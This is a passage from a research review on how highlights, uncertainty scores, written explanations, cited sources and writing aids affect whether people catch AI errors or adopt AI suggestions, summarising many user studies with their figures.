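Here r is the share of errors that the display marks, and a is the share that the editor finds without it. With the display, the editor finds a share m of the marked errors and u of the unmarked ones. In the example, u has to be above 13% for the editor to miss fewer errors with the display than without it. If the display marked only half the errors, u would have to be above 40%. If it marked 90%, the editor could ignore all unmarked text and still miss fewer errors than without the display.

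The formula leaves out needless edits. If the editor changes one in five of the 65 marked words that are already correct, those 13 edits take time and may introduce new mistakes. In the Italian results, translators with automatic highlights edited about three times as much text as those without, but their translations had no fewer errors, so many of the extra edits were probably unnecessary or a matter of taste.

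Evidence that people treat unmarked text as safe comes mainly from what they say. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." The behavioural evidence is consistent with this but limited. XCOMET failed to mark one of the planted translation errors, an added phrase, in either language. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with XCOMET highlights did. A difference that large on a single error could easily be chance.

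Highlights can't mark code missing from a program or a sentence missing from a translation, because there is no text to colour. The base 7 program also lacked code for one special case, which the tests didn't cover. Anyone who deleted the marked "0" passed every test and could submit a program that was still wrong. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights did so, about the same proportion as in the other groups, but they took less time (6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with probability highlights). Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a mark in the margin where something may be missing.

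Edit-based highlights are also limited by the past edits they are trained on. If programmers tend to overlook a certain kind of bug, the highlights will leave it unmarked too.

### Doubtful sentences in language-model answers

Highlights did better in an experiment with a current model and a very accurate detector. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents. Participants read GPT-5 answers, in which the researchers had often planted errors, and could open the source documents with a click. They had five minutes to read each answer and respond to its three questions.

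| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for sentences that contradict the source and sentences it doesn't support | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three highlighted versions did clearly better than the plain text, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the sources about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours and 9 times when explanations were added. The explanations may have replaced some checking, though the evidence for a real difference is weak.

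In this experiment, GPT-5 also served as the detector. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and 19 of the 501 sound ones, so r in the formula was 1 and readers could safely trust unmarked sentences. Detecting errors was much easier here than in ordinary use, since the errors were planted and the documents were short and unambiguous.

In a broader test, *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector that prompted a language model found at least part of only 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the misses as labelling mistakes. If that is right, the detector missed about 11% of the genuine errors. The detector also often got the boundaries wrong. When it marked too much, it included an average of 23 extra words, so a reader would have to work out which part of the marked text was wrong.

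Kamei and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong labels. They swapped the labels on 10 of 20 further answers, and participants scored 78.6% on those 10, compared with 90.0% on the rest. The lower score is about what people had achieved without highlights. However, the two sets contained different questions and everyone did this part last, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

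### Readers who can't judge the marked words

Translators and programmers can at least correct a marked word if they recognise the problem. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were good enough to share with a neighbour. Participants decided first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. Half of the 20 translations were safe to share.

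| Help | Final accuracy | Changed a right decision to a wrong one | Kept a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the translation | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The highlights were the only kind of help that did not significantly improve decisions. They marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read, whereas the two most effective kinds let people compare one piece of English text with another. When XCOMET found nothing to mark, the display showed "AI did not detect any errors". This message makes explicit the inference that unmarked text is safe, but the study didn't measure how often it misled people.

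Marking individual words can even make an answer more persuasive. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from gpt-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw words shaded red according to how improbable they were.

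People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not improve. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a wrong medical answer may consist largely of words to which the model assigned a high probability, so most of it would stay pale and look sound.

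Uncertainty scores for each reasoning step did not make people agree with the AI more often, but they did lead people to check its answers less. People opened the linked sources for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty scores, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of checking it elsewhere.

Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer, which encourages readers to agree instead of warning them. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models tag the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them. These highlights helped people short of time recognise correct answers more accurately and quickly, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones.

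## Explaining suggested wording and feedback to writers

Suggested wording usually has no single right answer, so a writer can reject a suggestion without making a mistake. Writers can also use a suggestion's wording without selecting it. *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who had written "I figured out that there was a mistake". One suggestion replaced "figured out" with "discovered", and another replaced "mistake" with "miscalculation". The writer combined them into "I discovered that there was a miscalculation". The tool recorded an acceptance only when someone selected a suggestion, so typing this sentence by hand would not have counted, even though both changes came from the AI.

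People may also reject a good suggestion because it doesn't sound like them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant. One participant rejected a suggestion they considered fine because they wanted to make the point in their own way. Others accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because they agreed with the content or admired the prose.

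Voice matters even more when readers value a message because a particular person wrote it. In *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to reply to real posts from online mental health communities with an AI tool. It could draft a reply or edit one the person had written, showing the old words struck through in red and the new ones in green. People's sense that a reply was theirs depended partly on how much of it the AI had written, but also on whether the intention was their own and whether they decided how to express it. The coloured edits let people decide phrase by phrase, but colour alone can't show why the new wording is better.

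An acceptance count doesn't show why writers accepted suggestions, and it includes sentences they soon delete. Writers may not know their reasons themselves. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), participants justified their decisions in writing. They often gave vague reasons for accepting a suggestion but usually named a specific fault when they rejected one.

### Judging paraphrases in a second language

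Explanations should be most useful to writers who can't tell whether a suggestion is good. In *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) watched 15 people write emails with their usual tools, such as Grammarly and Wordtune, and then interviewed them. The tools often offered several paraphrases without giving reasons for them.

Participants could often tell that a sentence was grammatical but not whether it would sound polite or rude to a professor. One worried that a boss might take "apply for leave" to mean resigning. People with better English had less trouble choosing.

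Eight people checked suggestions by looking for the words in human-written text, such as a dictionary's example sentences. Two compared the number of Google results for different phrases, and two watched YouTube lessons on an expression. Seven said they had given up on getting a result they were fully happy with. The researchers proposed four displays that could help: confidence scores, example sentences, charts of how common a phrase is, and written explanations.

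They later built versions of all four, along with back-translation, into a tool called ParaScope. The user selects some text and gets four paraphrases, with a button for each of the five aids. Each aid appears only when the user clicks its button, so the researchers could record which ones people wanted. In the study, 22 Korean university students each wrote an academic email, such as a request to correct a grade. They asked for paraphrases 258 times.

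| Aid | What it shows | Share of requests in which people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Each suggestion translated into Korean | 63.2% |
| Score | A quality percentage for each suggestion | 47.7% |
| Explanation | GPT-3.5's comments on tone and suitable contexts | 40.7% |
| Frequency | How often a phrase occurs in American texts | 8.9% |
| Example sentences | Published sentences that contain a phrase | 7.0% |

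People had to type a search to use the last two aids, and many found this too much effort. Some turned to them late in a decision, when they were still undecided after using the other aids.

People accepted a paraphrase in 67.4% of the requests where they used at least one aid and 44.6% of those where they used none. Acceptance was also significantly higher when they looked at the score or the explanation. Back-translation was the most popular aid, but it was not significantly linked to acceptance (p = 0.375). Writers can use a Korean translation to check what an English sentence means, but the translation may read smoothly even if the English is awkward or too casual. These writers were mainly worried about naturalness and tone. Back-translation was more useful in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, where people had to decide whether a translation was accurate enough to share.

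These figures don't show that the aids persuaded people to accept more suggestions. Some participants had already made a choice and used an aid to confirm it. Someone who could see at once that all four paraphrases were unsuitable had no reason to click on anything.

Writers with elementary English used aids in 92% of their requests on average, compared with 48% for upper-intermediate writers. The weaker writers also used ParaScope's score more. One relied on it because they thought the AI probably understood English better than they did. However, the score was high when a paraphrase kept the original meaning but changed the words and sentence structure. It did not measure politeness. A writer who chose the highest score to be safe might therefore have picked the sentence that had changed most. Ten participants wanted to know how ParaScope calculated the score or what it meant.

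Native speakers later compared 112 of the original sentences with the paraphrases that replaced them. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, they judged the paraphrase more fluent and more polite. This shows that the suggestions were generally good, but not that the aids helped writers choose among them. Writers had chosen only 12 of the 112 paraphrases without an aid, too few to compare with the rest, and the native speakers did not see the three suggestions each writer had rejected.

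Thirteen participants said having several aids made them more confident. Five found the amount of information stressful, and one said it made it harder to decide. Eleven wanted the same information about their own sentence, which ParaScope did not provide. Without it, a writer can compare the four suggestions with each other but can't easily tell whether any improves on the original.

### Measuring similarity to a suggestion

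Researchers can also compare the finished text with the suggestion, whether or not the writer accepted any of it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, did this with 47 people who read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of the tasks. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a bullet-point outline for the creative one.

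The simplest of their four measures compares words:

**word similarity = distinct words found in both texts ÷ distinct words found in either text**

For example, "The officer chose duty over friendship" and "The officer put duty before friendship" share four of their eight distinct words, so they score 0.5 although they mean the same thing. The measure of structure compares words together with their parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For meaning, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers and a formula compares the lists. The fourth measure checks whether the two texts have the same sentiment (positive, negative or neutral).

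Two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the texts people wrote without AI to the suggestion they would have seen.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Complete answer, not shown | Complete answer, shown | Outline, not shown | Outline, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
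| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

People who saw the complete answer wrote texts that were significantly closer to it in words, structure and sentiment. With the outline, only sentiment was significantly closer. Outlines may therefore leave writers more freedom, but the tasks also differed, and a creative task might produce more varied writing whatever help people get. The researchers ran many comparisons and treat the results as exploratory.

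The measures seem to miss some of the outline's influence. In groups of nearly equal size, 22 people said they had used the outline and 15 said they had used the complete answer. Among everyone who used a suggestion, 22 said it had given them direction and 10 said it had given them wording. A writer who develops an outline's main idea independently may use few of its words.

Welzel and Vincent call this kind of influence "adoption" and distinguish it from overreliance. All the suggestions they used were accurate, so a text that resembled one was not necessarily worse. They consider adoption a problem when writers don't notice it, when the text misrepresents the writer's views, or when it defeats the purpose of the task, as in an exam meant to test a student's own reasoning.

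### A live similarity display

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows these similarities as people write. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft rise or fall as it becomes more or less similar to that text. The editor doesn't prevent copying. Four students tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice.

One student saw a bar jump after pasting in some text. Another tried to push the bars down, and a third was reassured to see that the structure of their text was less similar than expected. The fourth decided, based on the bars, that they could rely on the AI more. The bars evidently affected how some students worked, but with only four students and no comparison group, it's unclear whether the display improves writing or reduces unwanted influence.

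A writer can also lower the word score by replacing words with synonyms while keeping the AI's argument. One participant interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described doing something similar with accepted suggestions: "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

### Topics that remain in people's own sentences

Bhat and colleagues looked for borrowed ideas in 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Of these people, 462 wrote without AI. The others had an assistant, based on the older language model GPT-3, that suggested text whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed it to favour one side, so some people saw mostly positive suggestions and others mostly critical ones.

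The researchers sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. With the critical assistant, 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the final text concerned addiction and distraction. Words that people wrote themselves on this topic made up 7.5% of what they submitted.

Across all topics, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the person had seen at least one suggestion about it. When the researchers counted only text people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, an effect they would have missed by counting only how many suggestions people accepted.

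The cause of this pattern is less certain, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who began writing about addiction would probably have seen more suggestions about it. This dependence on earlier text can't easily explain why the critical group wrote more about harms than people without AI did, and the positive group more about benefits. But that comparison includes text people accepted from the assistant, so it doesn't establish that suggestions changed what people wrote in their own words. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal, and they expect weaker effects from assistants that don't take sides.

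The interviews suggest how topics from the AI's suggestions could end up in people's own sentences. Some people accepted a general claim and added an example from their own life. Others disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a counterargument, which kept them on the topic the AI had chosen. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

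People still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One said the AI had not influenced them because they had turned down some of its suggestions. Asking writers whether the AI influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal this kind of influence. Justifying each suggestion separately might not reveal it either, because the bias lay in which topics the suggestions covered.

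### Telling writers about an AI's values

Another approach is to tell writers about the AI's general leanings before they start. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* with 149 people in India and the United States. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international values survey and presented its typical answers as bar charts. Participants then wrote two short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences.

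One group saw no charts, and another saw them before writing. A third group answered the survey questions themselves before seeing the charts, and a fourth did the same but saw their own answers beside the AI's. The researchers measured the acceptance rate and the share of the final text that came from the AI.

On average, the AI supplied 36.4% of the text in the group without charts and 23.8% in the group that saw only the charts before writing. Its share was also lower in the other two groups than in the group without charts, but not significantly. People accepted 8.7% of suggestions without the charts and 7.7% after seeing only the charts, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting only acceptances would therefore have shown no significant effect.

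The texts in the charts-only group were also less alike, and more of them contained specific details, such as a recipe that women in a small town had coveted. In the two groups that answered the survey before seeing the charts, the texts were slightly more alike than in the group without charts.

The charts may not explain the whole result, because the group without them answered the values survey before writing, while the charts-only group answered it afterwards. The analysis also treated each person's two texts as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

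The charts did not explain any particular suggestion, and most suggestions were neutral towards the values shown. If the charts did reduce reliance, they probably worked as a general reminder that the AI had a point of view. A reminder like this may encourage people to add more of their own words, but it can't show them which suggestion to change.

### Corrections that students don't open

Unlike suggested wording, some feedback on a draft concerns errors with a known correction. An explanation can also help the writer avoid the error next time, but it serves no purpose if the writer never reads it.

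In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) studied 20,255 drafts by 1,899 students in a university English course that gave automatic feedback on essays. Each comment highlighted an error, explained it and described what to do, but students had to make the correction themselves.

Almost half the students (49.76%) never opened the grammar tab. Students viewed 19,470 (13%) of the 144,790 comments the system produced. They viewed at least one comment on only one draft in seven. The students who used the feedback viewed an average of about 20 comments each over the course.

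The course rotated three systems, one that filled in fixed templates and two that used GPT-4o to write the comments. Four experienced teachers rated 581 comments. In a sample balanced across the systems, they gave the template comments 3.1 out of 5 for overall quality and the GPT-4o comments about 4.4. They judged that 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with almost all of the GPT-4o comments.

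Students' ratings hardly reflected this difference. They liked 90% of the template comments they rated and 93% to 95% of the others. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.1 to comments that students liked and 3.8 to those they disliked, a difference that could be due to chance.

Perhaps students cared less than teachers about the reason for a correction, as long as they knew what to change. But students rated only about 3% of the comments they viewed, so their ratings are weak evidence. The study had no group without explanations and did not test what students learned, so neither the teachers' approval nor the students' likes can show whether the explanations improved anyone's writing.

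### Explained and unexplained corrections

In *Explanations from ChatGPT*, Mousazadeh (2026) compared corrections with and without explanations. In a five-week study, fifty English learners in Iran, aged 15 to 20, wrote two argumentative essays and revised them using feedback from ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model. For half of the learners, the feedback also explained the relevant language rules.

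| | With explanations, before | With explanations, after | Without explanations, before | Without explanations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 68.3% | 78.6% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Overall writing (4-point scale) | 2.48 | 2.84 | 2.52 | 2.76 |

Students who saw explanations improved more at correcting the errors the feedback had pointed out. Their overall writing was not significantly better than the other group's, and neither was their awareness of how they learn, which Mousazadeh measured with a questionnaire.

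With only 50 students and a short course, the study could have missed a useful effect on overall writing. The 95% interval for the final difference between the groups runs from 0.32 points worse with explanations to 0.48 points better. The gain in corrections may not come from the reasons alone, because one of the prompts for explained feedback also asked ChatGPT for an example of correct usage, which a student could have imitated without understanding the rule.

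### Feedback that passes through a teaching assistant

In both of these studies, the students had to decide for themselves what to do with the AI's feedback. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, instead gave the AI's comments to 11 teaching assistants on an economics course with 354 students. Their tool, FeedbackWriter, uses GPT-4o to assess essays against a marking guide. For each item in the guide, it highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met the requirement, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can insert, edit or ignore the comment, and the student sees only what the teaching assistant includes.

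The researchers randomly assigned each assistant's class to AI-supported or ordinary feedback for the first assignment and swapped the conditions for the second. Students' average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision with AI-supported feedback, and from 50% to 67% with ordinary feedback. After adjustment for first-draft quality and other factors, the revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher with AI-supported feedback. Scores on a later knowledge test did not differ significantly, and the assistants spent about as long marking either way.

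The scoring may explain part of the measured improvement. GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same method that FeedbackWriter used to produce its comments, so students who followed those comments were revising towards the criteria used to score their drafts. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgements, which generally supports the scores but doesn't rule out that the scoring favoured the AI-supported group.

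The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether a student had met a requirement. About half of the comments they sent began as AI drafts, and another fifth came from a collection of comments from previous years. They sometimes added a hint or a quotation from the essay to show the student where to revise. They also cut parts of the AI's drafts, including explanations of why a missing point mattered, and one assistant said that busy students tend to skip long comments.

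Students also received more comments when assistants had the AI's help, an average of 10.5 on the first draft of the first assignment compared with 6.6 without it. The better revisions could therefore come from more complete feedback. Revisions tended to be better when assistants used more of the AI's critical comments, which fits this explanation. The trial can't show how much the AI's highlights or visible judgements contributed, because assistants always had them together with the drafted comments.

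### Highlights on the writer's own words

None of these writing studies isolates the effect of input highlights, which would show writers which words in their draft led the AI to its suggestion. In their 2023 interview study, Kim and colleagues suggested a similar feature that would display attention weights between the original words and the paraphrase. A learner might then notice, for example, which new expressions correspond to polite ones they already know. ParaScope did not include this display. The tool in the English course highlighted the error itself, which is closer to an error-span highlight, and always added a written explanation.

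FeedbackWriter came closest because it marked the essay sentences relevant to each judgement. However, GPT-4o picked those sentences when prompted, so they show where it found evidence but not how strongly each sentence influenced its judgement.

Assistants still found the highlights useful. When the AI disagreed with them, some read the highlighted sentences to understand its judgement and then reconsidered their own. They moved a highlight only 11 times across 703 essays, because students' scores and comments did not depend on the highlights. The small number of corrections is therefore poor evidence that the highlights were accurate.

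To find out whether input highlights help writers, an experiment would have to give two groups the same suggestions and show highlights to only one. Besides comparing acceptance rates, it would have to ask readers who didn't know which group a text came from to judge the finished writing, and ask the writers whether it still expressed what they meant.

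## Written explanations, sources and passages from language models

A language model can add a reason to any suggestion, and most chatbots do so by default. The model generates the reason one token at a time, as it does the answer, and nothing in this process guarantees that the reason matches the computation behind the answer. Highlights from LIME are instead based on measurements of the model, because LIME scores a word by deleting it and recording how the model's output changes.

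A language model can produce an argument for either side of a question. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a fluent paragraph each time.

An explanation like this can still help, because a reader can check its statements against a source. That check can show whether the answer is right, but not how the model reached it. When Kim and colleagues watched and interviewed 16 people using ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. One participant who knew more about language models objected that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

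### Eight versions of an answer

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and saw an answer to each from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Right and wrong answers each came in four forms: alone, with an explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

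| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw the answer alone, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

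Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. People rated how well each response justified its answer, and explanations without sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

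Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a display that helps people judge should. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.7. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, people would do better overall with the explanation whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most developers would expect their system to exceed that, so a test of average accuracy would favour including the explanation, even though people would accept more of the AI's errors.

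Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

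At least some people evidently read the explanations closely, but more than two-thirds of the responses agreed with an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for three particular questions rather than being randomly assigned, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons.

### Whole articles, retrieved paragraphs and written reasons

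Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how people check facts that an AI has extracted from documents, a common task in research and law. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, had extracted all 15 facts correctly, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong answers. On average, 70% of the answers people saw were correct.

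One group of 54 could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that BM25, the word-overlap formula, ranked as closest to the answer. A third saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS, with no access to the article.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
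| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the first two rows if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In that case:

**share of judgements right − share of answers accepted = 0.6 × share of wrong answers rejected − 0.3**

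For the group with written explanations, the left side is 80.8% − 86.5%, or −0.057, so people rejected about 41% of the wrong answers.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but people with written explanations caught clearly fewer wrong answers. They also accepted nearly every correct answer, and because most answers were correct, this made up for most of the errors they missed. A company that measured only accuracy and speed would probably choose the written explanations.

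The explanations may have been especially misleading for two reasons. First, participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had prompted GPT-OSS to justify why the answer was appropriate. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent review. GPT-OSS sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Second, participants couldn't compare the explanation with the article. Access to it would probably have helped, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an explanation agreed with fewer wrong answers if they also had sources.

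People who saw the written explanations did not trust them any more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. They trusted the AI that extracted the answers more than the other groups did, even though its answers were equally accurate in every group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers may have concluded that the AI was more accurate.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with written explanations. People with retrieved paragraphs rejected more correct answers, possibly because three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a summary.

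### Why accepting 70% proves little

Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate because 70% of the answers were correct. A rate far above 70% means that people accepted some wrong answers. But a rate of exactly 70% isn't evidence of good judgement, because an agreement rate doesn't indicate which answers people accepted. Someone who accepted 70 out of 100 answers at random would correctly accept or reject only about 58 of them.

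The results show this on a smaller scale. The group with the full article came closest to 70%, but by the estimates above it accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers and rejected about one in eleven correct ones. The group with retrieved paragraphs was further from 70% but rejected more of the wrong answers.

### Flawed reasoning steps

Some assistants also display a chain of thought, text in which the model works towards its answer in steps. A reader who follows the steps might be expected to notice if one is missing or false. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

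The researchers took sound reasoning from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, and made flawed versions by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
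|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, but fewer than 40% noticed a missing step, which leaves no wrong statement on the page to object to. Since 15.5% reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the reports of missing steps were probably guesses. A missing step also hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict. This matters in practice because Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in the ordinary reasoning of six models that work with images and text.

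The researchers also varied the wording. Confident phrases, such as "it is evident that", lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. They did not measurably change agreement or trust, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. The 39% estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may also have stopped some people from reporting errors that weren't there.

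Participants were probably more alert in this experiment than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Moral questions also have no agreed correct answers. A person can notice a flaw in the reasoning and still reasonably agree with the conclusion, so agreeing isn't necessarily overreliance.

### Getting people to open a source

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 responses that included sources, or about one in four. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time they could. In the earlier sessions, where a researcher watched people use ChatGPT, the click rate was 63.8%, so people may check more when someone is watching.

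When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even after people had opened a source, 63% of their responses were wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. The links led to whole web pages, so readers still had to find the sentence that answered the question.

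Click rates on commercial chatbots seem to be no higher. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

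The result was very different in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence passages for every claim they assessed and only three opened none. Each participant saw eight claims with a verdict from Qwen2.5, an open 14-billion-parameter language model, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The passages opened beside the verdict, so participants could check them without visiting another website, which may explain much of the difference. The task was also about checking, and participants had up to five minutes for each claim.

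Written explanations reduced this checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and the model's certainty, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. Across all groups, people accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between those who saw explanations and those who didn't. The explanations quoted or summarised the passages, so readers could compare the two, which people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues couldn't do.

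Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether they would have judged as well without it. It was also easy to choose "do more research" instead of using a verdict, because participants didn't have to do the research. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged passages by their appearance, taking numbers and statistics as a sign of reliability.

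The wording of an answer can affect whether people check its citation, too. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot with six people by Sohn, Hong and Park, found that people checked the citation for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. After checking, they adopted 58% of the answers whose citation matched and 16% of those whose citation was unrelated. Six people are too few to estimate the size of either effect.

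### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A passage about the right disease that doesn't establish the diagnosis is harder to dismiss than an unrelated citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, an open language model, with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They had to rate whether each passage supported the system's answer before they could revise their own.

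Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, which means that they accepted about two-thirds of the useful corrections and kept about two-thirds of the correct answers that the system contradicted. These averages conceal a sharp divide:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
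| RSR | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When the system was wrong and no passage seemed to support the system's answer, the physicians almost always kept their own correct answer. When they thought a passage did support that wrong answer, they gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

On questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found support in a passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Relying on apparent support therefore helped on average, but it gives physicians little protection against wrong answers that seem well supported, which are the hardest to catch.

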